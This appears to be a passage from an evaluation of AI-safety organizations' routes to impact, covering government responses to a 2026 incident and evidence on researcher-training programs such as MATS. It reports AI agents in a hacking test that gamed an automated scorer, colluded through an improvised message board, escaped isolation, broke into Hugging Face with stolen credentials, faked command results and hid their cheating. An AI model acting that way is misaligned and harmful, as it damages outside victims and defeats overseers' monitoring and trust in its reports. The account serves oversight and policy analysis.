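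The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit known for its scenario *AI 2027*, asks for much more. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI partly because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) asked the government to force more transparency on the industry and to slow the automation of AI research. By recent estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic each spend around half of their computing power on AI research and development, and Kokotajlo gave 10% as an example of a lower share. If the policy worked, progress toward automated research at both companies would visibly slow, a test of success that few other claims on this route include.

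### The July 2026 break-in

The best test of this route so far began by accident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI had switched off some of its models' usual safeguards to measure how well they could hack. Most of the agents in the test ran on an unreleased research model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. OpenAI had unintentionally included target programs that were impossible to attack in the intended way, an estimated 30 to 40% of the total. Agents given these targets began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found that they could leave messages in a system that supplied them with software.

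METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent gave others hundreds of assignments. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce the right answer to any task, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI had never turned on such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

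OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to July 11–13 in its technical report. The agents obtained internal passwords and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16, but OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity until July 19. It informed Hugging Face the next day and the public on July 21. By the time OpenAI realized its models were responsible, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

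OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop this. Agents had been leaving one another notes since May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to agents using an improvised message board but advised that the test could continue. About a week later the agents' activity knocked out the software system, and responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI fixed several weaknesses and resumed its hacking tests on July 7, but the agents found another way out the next day. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

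### What the investigators could examine

On July 29 OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation of the agents' behavior. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR, spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two. OpenAI invited them back twice, the second time to fill gaps in the data that they had pointed out in a draft. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited written reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They also used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

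OpenAI limited the investigators to seven agreed questions about the period from June 26 to July 13. They could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes. The scope also excluded the earlier message boards and a later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigators had no access to the research model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers. OpenAI could redact any non-public information and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR said its report flagged every redaction important to its conclusions.

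This was far less access than METR had requested in its proposal a day before the agreement. It had wanted investigators to run every model involved, search the training data for similar behavior, and ideally retrain models without parts of that data to see what changed. Without that access, the team could describe what the agents did but not how they came to do it. It also could not tell whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. A legislator deciding whether to regulate would particularly want to know these things. Kokotajlo compared the arrangement to investigating a worker's death at Jurassic Park without being able to ask about the other dinosaur escapes.

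The evidence had weaknesses even within the agreed scope. The transcripts were so long that the team had to delegate much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents sometimes overlooked data and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, their summary did not make clear that an agent's use of stolen credentials was malicious and deceptive. The investigators did not catch the model lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. Some activity was missing from the records, and about 7% of the transcripts contained command results faked by the agents under investigation. The fakes METR found were small and obvious, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones.

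METR also disclosed a conflict of interest that any similar investigation will face. Its staff knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and this affected their judgment calls while drafting and agreeing redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. The main facts are probably sound, given how much of the raw material they saw, but the conflict may have affected what the report emphasizes. OpenAI's own report is the better source on the company's missed alerts, because the agreement kept METR from examining them.

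### What the incident caused

OpenAI's own changes are the easiest to attribute. Its technical report describes plans to tighten network controls in its research systems, monitor agents' written reasoning, strengthen alignment training, and centralize incident response. On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026).

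OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for a second time, from September 20 to October 1, because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI then adopted a longer list of safeguards. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The second pause suggests that OpenAI had become quicker to stop, but also that its first fixes had left a gap.

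Politicians took up the incident within weeks. On August 6, Rep. Lieu's office argued in *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) that a human who had done the same would have committed a felony. On September 4, three state legislators from California, New York and Illinois called the agents' behavior "a warning shot to us all", according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They asked the companies to agree on a safety pact among themselves, which is a more modest step than legislation.

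Senators from both parties demanded information. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on September 9. Josh Hawley, a Republican, sent 16 questions and opened a subcommittee investigation, citing "new, disturbing evidence", according to midian182 in *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. Hawley acted after OpenAI had published its internal findings, and his letter described OpenAI's reported failure to respond adequately to what it had discovered. METR's report had not covered that failure, so some of the evidence Hawley acted on seems to have come from OpenAI itself.

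METR's work mattered more at the hearing on September 30. The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) lists Painter and Apollo Research's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, as witnesses. Kokotajlo also testified. Painter gave the senators METR's figures for the message board and the attack. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Hobbhahn told them, "These are our warning shots," and that next time "we may not be so lucky". Hobbhahn recommended independent evaluations throughout a model's development, stronger monitoring, and steps to keep models' reasoning readable. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) describes scheming models as a new kind of insider threat, which appears to help an organization while secretly working against it.

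Some details of the incident did not reach the hearing. Painter said the agents had spent days trying to conceal their cheating, and Kokotajlo cited the incident as an example of AI systems that pursue their own goals and sometimes hide it. The agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer, but a senator could easily have concluded from these statements that they were hiding from people. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, notes that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". Evidence on this route has to remain accurate after a busy official summarizes it, so an organization should decide in advance which qualifications a summary must keep.

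The incident also led a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology to sue OpenAI in California on September 29 under the state's computer-access law. The group wants an injunction barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing other people's systems without permission. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

Warning evidence apparently carries more weight when there is a victim. In May 2026 METR had already published 44 cases in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including by escaping from test environments and hiding what they had done. The senators' letters, the hearing and the lawsuit came only after agents had attacked a company that could complain to the police. This is discouraging for organizations that hope to persuade governments before anyone gets hurt, although METR's earlier work helped it respond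 quickly to the attack.

### What was already under way

Other government actions in the second half of 2026 are harder to attribute to the incident because they rely on laws or continue campaigns that predate it.

Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December. Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped from tests and hacked other systems, and these incidents were clearly the reason. But the EU had adopted its AI Act two years earlier, and the Commission's powers to enforce it against makers of general-purpose models took effect on August 2.

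The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency began its inquiry in the summer and sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The timing is consistent with a response to the break-in, but the range of documents suggests the agency also had other concerns.

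The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it with ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents, which is close to what METR wants, and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". Governments had been issuing joint declarations on AI safety since 2023, so they might well have issued another without the break-in.

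Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Sanders had been campaigning about who controls AI since at least February, but the incident may have affected the bill's timing or prospects. He also drew on people who had studied the incident. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* lists Cotra among the speakers for a bipartisan briefing on September 16.

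California was also considering independent checks on AI companies before July. CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework* discusses METR's report alongside SB 813, a bill from the legislative session that began in 2025.

### Which responses have legal force

| Response | Position by early December 2026 | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's new safeguards | In use at OpenAI | None outside the company, which can change them |
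| Safety commitments at the White House, September 29 | AI executives have signed | None; President Trump called them "morally binding" |
| Senators' letters and hearing | Altman declined to testify | None without a subpoena |
| Hawley's bill on liability for AI agents | Hawley announced it on September 29 | None unless Congress passes it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Before Congress | None unless Congress passes it |
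| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies have signed | None; it has no deadlines or common risk limits |
| Lawsuit over the break-in | OpenAI contests it | A court could order OpenAI to comply |
| FTC inquiry | Agency has issued subpoenas | Companies must answer, but need not change their models yet |
| EU AI Act | Commission is preparing investigations | Binding, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

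The EU has the strongest powers. The Commission can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the European market and impose fines. But the break-in happened during internal testing, and some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the Act doesn't cover the kind of incident that prompted the investigations.

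Less than five months is a short time for a legislature, so the lack of a new federal law is weak evidence against the route. The incident changed OpenAI's practices and what senators asked about. An organization can fairly claim to have informed that debate, but it would need to point to a rule that developers now have to follow to claim that its evidence constrained them.

### A proposal and an agency

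After the incident, officials heard many different requests. Lieu's office wanted a kill switch, the state legislators wanted a pact, Hawley wanted liability and Kokotajlo wanted less computing power spent on AI research. In a September 16 letter, a coalition that included the research nonprofit FAR.AI asked the Senate for binding government standards and mandatory, independent audits. The letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), also urged Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

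Liability was probably the closest to ready. At the hearing Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, pointed out that courts could already apply the law on negligence, defective products and unfair business practices. Criminal law is harder to use because many offenses require proof of human intent. Ohm recommended strict liability, under which a developer would pay for certain harms even without proof that it had been careless. Hawley's planned bill is narrower. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that the bill would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment.

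The technical proposals need more work before they could become law. A law requiring readable reasoning would have to define it, and a regulator would have to test for it. Hobbhahn told the senators that a year earlier, one OpenAI model had shown reasoning that people could not fully understand, and that researchers had no reliable way to monitor such a model. A cap on computing power for AI research would need a legal definition of that research and a way to measure how much computing power a company uses for it. Organizations on this route could work out these details before the next incident, when officials will again have little time.

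But having a bill ready isn't enough. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced one in September 2025, ten months before the break-in, that would make the Department of Energy run a testing program for advanced AI. The bill explicitly covers loss of control, and Blumenthal was still asking colleagues to support it at the hearing. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce another safety bill in mid-September, but IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thought the chance of passing any such law before the November election might be remote.

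Someone also has to enforce the law. Common Dreams quotes two experts who wrote that no government agency "has both the mandate and expertise" to investigate what happened at OpenAI. As far as the experts knew, everyone who had examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. The experts proposed a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and work with groups such as METR. This would fix the weakest part of METR's investigation, which is that the developer chose the questions. Evaluators could help train the body's staff, but they can't give it legal powers.

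### Trust across parties

Officials must also trust the people who provide the evidence. In September 2026, critics attacked outside evaluators, including individuals at METR, for their ties to AI companies and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated AI as a major danger. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives considered existing evaluators too close to the leading companies.

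The critics were concerned that one of the lead investigators of the break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September. They were also concerned that an Anthropic employee had recently moved to METR. A METR spokesperson answered that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended, and METR has said it takes no money from frontier developers. AI companies and safety officials added that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at a developer are well qualified to evaluate its models.

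An evaluator that refuses developers' money depends on philanthropy instead, and much of the philanthropic money for AI safety comes from people connected with effective altruism. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. As such sums grow, it matters more politically who gives them. The answer about timing covers the investigation but not later work, since METR will presumably evaluate OpenAI again. Kokotajlo's position raises a similar question, because he testified alongside Hobbhahn and also sits on Apollo's board. None of this makes the evidence wrong, and the investigators' numbers are based on records that OpenAI also holds. But skeptics will accept the evidence more readily if some of the people who vouch for it come from outside this community.

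The suggested replacements also have problems. The head of AI at Booz Allen, a defense contractor that evaluates AI for clients, complained to Curi that many existing tests focus on performance and leave out important risks. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review one another's models, which would have fierce competitors judging each other. A White House official thought the companies should reach a consensus themselves and said they had "every right, reason and ability to throttle their models" if they considered the situation dire.

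The charge of partisanship fits the hearing poorly, because Hawley, the Republican chairman, invited METR, Apollo and Kokotajlo. But Hawley is at odds with much of his party. The other Republicans on the subcommittee mostly stressed competition with China, while the Democrats focused on mandatory standards. There are some signs of agreement elsewhere. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* describes a letter in which a Democratic and a Republican senator asked the administration for a comprehensive approach to AI safety. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so evidence that persuades only one party will rarely produce a law.

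### Evidence that also speeds up the race

A finding that alarms legislators can also excite investors, and critics make this complaint about METR's best-known work, the time-horizon graph. METR gives AI agents a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each task takes a human expert. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. When METR published the graph in March 2025, the best models had a horizon of about an hour, and it had been doubling roughly every seven months. At that rate, it would reach eight hours in about 21 months.

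*measuring is not enough anymore* (2026) questions whose decisions this information improved. A New York Times article noted that both techno-optimists and people worried about AI had seized on the graph. An Atlantic article used it to discuss whether AI was a financial bubble. The venture capital firm Sequoia called the performance of agents on long tasks the one exponential curve to bet on. The essay argues that investors and AI companies can profit from such information, while ordinary users already have a fair idea of what AI can do. It also compares the graph to Moore's law, the prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling. Chip companies came to treat that prediction as a schedule to meet, and AI companies might do the same with METR's trend.

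The essay itself accepts that governments may have learned something useful from the graph. In reply to the essay, a commenter pointed out that the models that established the trend came out before the graph did, and argued that progress depends on computing power and research rather than on anyone's belief in the trend. *AI 2027* also used the graph to help estimate when AI might automate programming, and its scenario brought a warning to a wide audience.

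The harm is plausible but unproven, as is much of the benefit. The reply about dates is only partly convincing, because it can't rule out an effect on investment after March 2025. But the essay mostly shows who quoted the graph and doesn't show that anyone invested because of it. Investors also had plenty of other evidence that AI was improving, including the companies' sales.

The graph may also be a poor guide to some dangers. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks are simpler than real work. One is that no task involves interacting with other autonomous agents. The graph measures what one agent can do, so it gave little warning of what the agents in the Hugging Face incident could do together. They achieved things that they could not have achieved alone, partly because some were willing to fail their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

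*measuring is not enough anymore* suggests a better kind of measurement, whose results show a developer what to change. For example, a test of how easily people can monitor a model gives the developer a reason to make the model easier to monitor. An incident report can also give the developer a reason to make changes, since an account of agents attacking another company makes those agents less appealing to customers.

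Even so, evidence that a model is dangerous can also show that it is powerful. At the hearing on the break-in, Senator Joni Ernst said that if the United States paused, China would not, and Senator Gary Peters described policymakers as caught "between a rock and a hard place". Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so tightly, would let rogue agents loose in its own economy. Officials who share Ernst's view could accept everything METR found and still decide to build faster. An organization that wants a different response also needs to address competition with China, for example by proposing a safeguard that slows development very little or a limit that both countries could verify.

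## Checking claims to train researchers

Every other route needs skilled people. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, for example, depended on three people who could spend days at OpenAI reading agents' reasoning. Training programs try to increase the supply by recruiting and teaching people, and expect them to do useful safety work that they would not otherwise have done.

A graduate then reduces risk only by following some other route, such as testing a model for a developer, building a monitor or briefing a senator. Programs seldom say which route they expect graduates to follow. In the call for applicants to its winter 2027 program, MATS (2026) says it is dedicated to "solving the talent pipeline bottleneck" in alignment and security research. This explains why more researchers might help, but not who will act on their work. Checking the claim therefore means checking the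 routes graduates take and several earlier steps.

### What the programs report

MATS is easier to check than most programs because it has surveyed its graduates. In an appeal for 2026 funding, Kidd, who co-leads MATS, reported 446 alumni. Of those who finished before 2025, 80% worked on AI safety and 10% had founded safety organizations or teams.

A 2024 survey shows how uncertain such a figure can be. MATS contacted the alumni of its first four programs, and 72 replied, a response rate of 46%. Of these, 49% had a job or internship in alignment or control and 29% did alignment research independently, for a total of 78%. The response rate implies about 157 alumni in all. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the 85 who didn't reply worked in alignment, to 90%, if all of them did. It was probably below 78%, because people who have left a field have less reason to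 answer a survey about it.

MATS said at the time that it was also looking up where each graduate worked, mostly from public information. The later figure of 80% may therefore be more complete, but Kidd doesn't explain in the appeal how MATS arrived at it or what counts as working on AI safety. MATS ran another survey in 2025 and received 123 replies. According to an unsigned analysis of data from MATS (2026), successful and engaged alumni were more likely to respond, so the results should be treated as an upper bound.

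Other programs publish less. Apart Research runs weekend research hackathons, called Sprints, that anyone can join, as well as longer fellowships. The impact figures in Apart Research's *About* include more than 8,700 Sprint participants, 1,700 projects, 100 fellows and 60 publications. These are outputs in a logic model, and they don't show what participants did next. Sprints cost so little that they could be worthwhile even if only a few participants in a hundred went on to safety work, but Apart would have to follow up with participants to find out.

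The founder of ML4Good, another training program, writes in *Best practices already exist* (2026) that about 150 of its roughly 400 alumni work in the field, and advises readers to discount the figure because of its source. That share is less than half of MATS's, but ML4Good isn't necessarily less useful. It may have changed more careers if few of its participants were already heading for safety work.

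### How many would have entered anyway

Suppose a program trains 100 people and 80 of them enter the field. If 60 of the 80 would have entered without it, the program has added 20 people. The table varies the number who would have entered anyway. All the numbers are invented except the cost, which uses Kidd's figure of $40,800 for each extra MATS fellow.

| Would have entered anyway | Additional entrants | Cost per additional entrant |
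|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | $102,000 |
| 60 | 20 | $204,000 |
| 75 | 5 | $816,000 |

In all three cases, the program could truthfully advertise that 80% of its graduates work in AI safety. It could even reduce the number of people entering the field if a bad experience put some of them off. One respondent to the 2024 survey wrote that MATS had made them feel out of place in the field and slowed their involvement.

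The table leaves out any benefit to the people who would have entered anyway. If the program helped each of those 60 people start six months sooner, it gained 30 person-years of work, as much as the 20 additional people would do in their first 18 months. Starting sooner could matter a great deal if the most dangerous systems are only a few years away. There is some evidence of such a benefit in the 2024 survey, where 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months.

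How a program selects people affects both numbers. MATS asks applicants which AI safety courses they have taken and how long they have engaged with the subject, according to its *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* It also scores how closely their ranking of AI risks matches a reference list. This may be a sensible way to find committed researchers, but committed people are the most likely to have entered the field without help. In the 2024 survey, 30% of respondents said they would have attended without any stipend.

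Kidd argues that the alternatives to MATS are poor. Many rejected applicants are proficient researchers or engineers who can't find anything better. Kidd expects that without such programs, junior researchers would apply for grants, move to a research hub and hope a mentor answered their emails. This is a good reason to think that MATS makes people productive sooner, but weaker evidence that they would have given up without it, since someone willing to move across the world on a small grant is already quite determined.

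MATS asked alumni whether their publications would have happened without the program, but did not ask the same about their careers. It reports that 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened. Because MATS combines the two answers, readers can't tell how many alumni chose "possibly". The most common type of publication was a post on the forum LessWrong.

80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* is more careful about how many careers it credits to training. BlueDot Impact's courses have reached more than 7,000 people, of whom nearly 1,000 now have full-time AI safety jobs. 80,000 Hours assumes that the courses made each of them about 10% more likely to join the field, and so credits BlueDot with the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. This is the right kind of correction, but the 10% is an assumption. At 2% the total would be about 20 careers, and at 30% about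 300.

The largest body of evidence in favor of such programs comes from one of their funders. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), by Asya Bergal, who makes grants for this kind of work at Coefficient Giving, reports on a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed fairly likely to. Asked for the four most important influences on their careers, 60% named at least one program or organization that Bergal's team funded. University groups came up most often, at 25%, while only 2% named MATS, which was then quite new. Bergal warns that some respondents came through the programs themselves, and that getting the survey from the programs' funder may have brought those programs to mind.

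The survey also left out people who attended the same programs but went into something else, so it can't show how much the programs raised anyone's chance of entering the field. Several programs can also claim the same person. Adam Kaufman, now at Redwood Research, told Bergal that Harvard's AI safety student group, a conversation at a retreat and an internship at Redwood through MATS had all been important. Claims about organizations can overlap in the same way. Kidd lists Timaeus among the groups that MATS alumni founded, and Manifund cites its early grant to Timaeus as a success. Both claims may be right, but a donor who added up the totals would count Timaeus twice.

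### Following up the near misses

A program could learn much more by tracking the applicants it almost accepted. For its summer 2026 program, MATS made about 120 offers from some 2,200 applications and waitlisted another 63 people. The two groups may not differ much in ability, because in MATS's data from three earlier programs, application information explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. A coding test predicted who would be accepted but not how mentors later rated them.

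Suppose that two years later, 80% of the people offered a place and 60% of the people on the waiting list worked in AI safety. The difference would be 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 14 points. One year's data could therefore show that the program probably helped, but not whether it added 6 people per hundred or 34. Combining several years would narrow the range.

The people with offers were probably somewhat stronger than those who narrowly missed out, which would exaggerate the program's effect. MATS could avoid this by choosing at random among candidates it considers equally good. A second problem is that rejected people keep trying. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the summer applicants had applied before. Other rejected applicants may join a different fellowship. If most near misses found another way into the field,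 the comparison would show that an offer from MATS made little difference, although training in general might still matter. A donor deciding whether to pay for more places at MATS mainly needs to know how much difference a MATS offer makes.

### Whether there are jobs and mentors

80,000 Hours estimates that a little over a thousand people worked full-time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2025. It also quotes an estimate that programs would train around 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026. Some people attend more than one program and the field has grown, but it would have to grow very fast to employ all the fellows. Programs are still expanding. Kairos (2026), which runs SPAR, a large research training program, has raised $50 million.

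Late in 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described a shortage of senior people able to supervise others. Each senior person can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops, so even organizations with money to spare hire only people who need little help. Interviewees said they relied heavily on references from people who had worked with the candidate. MATS fellows leave with such a reference, which may explain much of the program's success at placing them. But a reference can help one candidate get a job over another without increasing the number of jobs.

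In the invented example, if 10 of the 20 additional entrants took jobs that other suitable candidates would have filled, the field gained only 10 workers, plus whatever advantage the entrants in those jobs had over the runners-up. 80,000 Hours says the gap between the best candidate for a safety job and the next is often significant.

Founders are a partial exception because they create jobs. Marius Hobbhahn says Apollo Research "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", where he developed its research agenda and met its first staff. He also credits personal grants, encouragement from others and seed funding from philanthropists. One organization of Apollo's size could still justify many fellowships that had no effect.

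Other graduates struggle to find stable work. One respondent to the 2024 survey had applied for AI safety positions for years and found living on short-term grants too stressful. A program that counts independent researchers as successes should report separately how many have funding and how many still want a job.

The worst shortages may be outside research. *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* (2026) argues that organizations lack generalists, who run programs and keep the organizations working. 80,000 Hours reports that IAPS, a policy institute, received thousands of applications for one round of its fellowship, but when it advertised for someone to help run the fellowship, only a few qualified people applied.

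### Which problems graduates work on

Mentors largely decide what fellows at MATS work on. Fellows apply to "streams", each with its own research agenda, and the streams described in MATS's *Autumn 2026* differ in how much choice they give fellows. The mentors of a stream on scheming models set the overall direction, while one biosecurity mentor gives fellows a lot of freedom. MATS's choice of mentors therefore probably affects which problems its graduates pursue more than any other decision it makes.

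The streams also show the routes to reducing AI risk that MATS's statement of purpose leaves out. The Alignment Research Center's stream works on a theoretical account of neural networks. The AI Futures Project's stream covers forecasting and ways to influence important decisions, and Anthropic's includes control and oversight methods that a developer could use. Someone assessing MATS could sort its graduates by stream and apply the checks for each route. Few organizations could be sorted this easily from public information.

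The 2024 survey asked alumni for their theories of change. One alumnus who was joining Anthropic hoped that their research would inform safety work and policies there and elsewhere. Another planned to break neural networks into understandable parts so that interpretability could "get started properly", which would allow research on the foundations of agency to start, and then alignment research. The first plan depends on decisions at a company and the second on three research programs succeeding in order, a difference that is lost when both people are counted as "working on AI safety".

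Training also commits people to problems that may become less important. Many of the alumni who planned to continue in research in 2024 were interested in mechanistic interpretability, the detailed reverse-engineering of models. By late 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had moved away from the most ambitious version of it. The graduates' technical skills should carry over, but a program that advertises how many people it trained in a subject ought to check how many of them still think it is worth pursuing.

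Some graduates recruit or train others. Bergal thinks many people now joining organizations such as Apollo and METR would do more good this way, because someone who persuades one equally talented friend to join has nearly doubled their lifetime impact. This is true only if the friend's work is valuable. If the friend's work is to recruit a third person, its value depends on what the third person does, and eventually somebody has to affect a developer or a government.

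### Graduates who join frontier developers

In 2025 MATS reported that more than 200 of its alumni worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Britain's AI Security Institute, RAND, Redwood Research, METR, Apollo and other organizations. MATS gave one total for developers and the groups that evaluate them, so readers can't tell how many alumni went to each. Applicants to the Anthropic stream are told more directly that its fellows often end up at Anthropic, Redwood or OpenAI.

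The main argument for joining a developer is access to its models and training, which outsiders lack. Methods developed inside the company also reach production more easily, as Anthropic's training against blackmail did. Teichman's interviewees said that some problems, such as how to make a model safer without making it worse at coding, can't be studied outside the companies at all. But developers fill most of the roles for this work with engineers they already employ. Graduates are more likely to get research positions, where they have less direct control over the product.

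Critics' first worry is that graduates will help build more powerful AI. Only one of the 72 respondents in 2024 said they worked on AI capabilities. MATS later listed three alumni who did such work, including two who had not replied in time for the statistics. According to MATS, one worked on Anthropic's pretraining team, which handles the first and largest stage of a model's training, and another combined pretraining with alignment.

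A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* who refers to MATS graduates as "our alumni" has since put their ratio of safety jobs to capabilities jobs at 8 to 1. If 80% of alumni work on safety, around 10% would work on capabilities, compared with 1.4% in the survey. The survey may have missed these people, or they may have changed jobs since.

The same commenter thinks that one new safety researcher makes up for about 100 new capabilities researchers, though 10 would also be a reasonable estimate. On either estimate, eight safety recruits for every capabilities recruit is an excellent ratio. The harm would outweigh the benefit only if each capabilities recruit did more than eight times as much harm as a safety recruit does good. That is possible if most safety research achieves nothing, which another commenter believes. A full calculation would also have to account for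 what each person would have done without MATS, since some of the engineers might have joined a developer anyway.

Another objection is to the movement's whole record. One commenter argues that concern about AI risk helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so field-building may have done more harm than good. Bergal replies that anyone who blames the movement for those companies should also credit it with the wider effort to prevent catastrophe, and that so much money now goes into AI that a few more recruits will hardly speed it up. The second point is persuasive about future graduates, whatever the movement's earlier effects were.

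It doesn't address the worry about independence. One more safety researcher makes little difference to a developer with thousands of employees, but losing one may force an evaluator with a few dozen staff to drop a project. Developers can also pay far more. And employees have a lot to lose by disagreeing with their employer, as the dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers showed, whereas an outside evaluator can publish an unwelcome conclusion and keep its staff.

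Joining a developer therefore looks most valuable for people who build methods, which need access and engineers' help, and least valuable for people who would mainly contribute an independent judgment of that developer. If a company's safety team has a fixed number of positions, an extra applicant may not enlarge it. A program could help donors judge the value of these placements by reporting graduates' employers and roles separately, two and five years after they finish.

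### Junior researchers and AI agents

AI agents can now do much of the work that junior researchers used to learn on. Teichman's interviewees said that experienced engineers got far more out of these tools because they noticed badly designed code that juniors accepted. The interviewees expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years, and judgment about which research to pursue to become more valuable. These changes may come sooner, given how well AI agents did against experienced researchers in the study by Chen and colleagues.

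One commenter on Bergal's essay guessed that half of the people who start on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems at research, and favored putting less effort into recruiting beginners. Another replied that most of the field's value comes from helping people understand AI and respond to it, not from research. Bergal has seen many people go from first involvement to useful work in less than a year. Both points are stronger for policy and communication than for technical research, where a mentor may soon get more help from AI agents than from a beginner. If mentors chose to work with agents instead, training programs would lose the mentors they depend on, and the field would have fewer ways to produce its next senior researchers.

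MATS has begun to offer more than introductory training. It added a track for founders and people who build the field, and planned a one- to two-year residency for senior researchers. In its winter 2027 program, technical fellows can receive up to $16,000 a month for computing power, two and a half times their stipend. MATS still welcomes technical applicants without machine learning experience if they show strong reasoning and research potential, which makes sense if judgment is becoming scarcer than coding skill.

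Judgment is hard to assess in 12 weeks. Some of Teichman's interviewees said three-month projects were often too short to tell independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. MATS offers extensions of 6 to 12 months, and has recently accepted about 80% of the fellows who applied. The share of its graduates who later choose their own research problems or supervise other people would be a better measure of what employers say they need than the share who work in AI safety.

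## Checking claims to achieve a theoretical breakthrough

Extra researchers have limited value if the field still lacks a method that would work on AI systems more capable than people. Some organizations hope to find one through theory. On this route, a mathematical or conceptual result gives developers a way to align systems that testing alone could not verify, and the developers then use it. Testing falls short because a developer can run only a limited number of tests, and a capable model may recognize them. Someone who understood why a model behaves well could predict whether it would keep doing so in untested situations.

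### The Alignment Research Center's plan, then and now

In the Alignment Research Center's early days, its founder, Paul Christiano, considered its theory of change fairly straightforward. The Center would look for algorithmic ideas that worked in practice, that AI companies could adopt immediately, and that would leave everyone better prepared for later alignment problems. Christiano expected to get the ideas adopted by publishing them, consulting for the companies, and advising people who were pressing the companies to take alignment seriously. Later the Center might also give concrete advice on algorithms or on how to deploy a model. Some companies would want this advice, and others might follow it to please employees or funders. If adoption proved difficult, researchers would at least have a shared proposal to campaign for.

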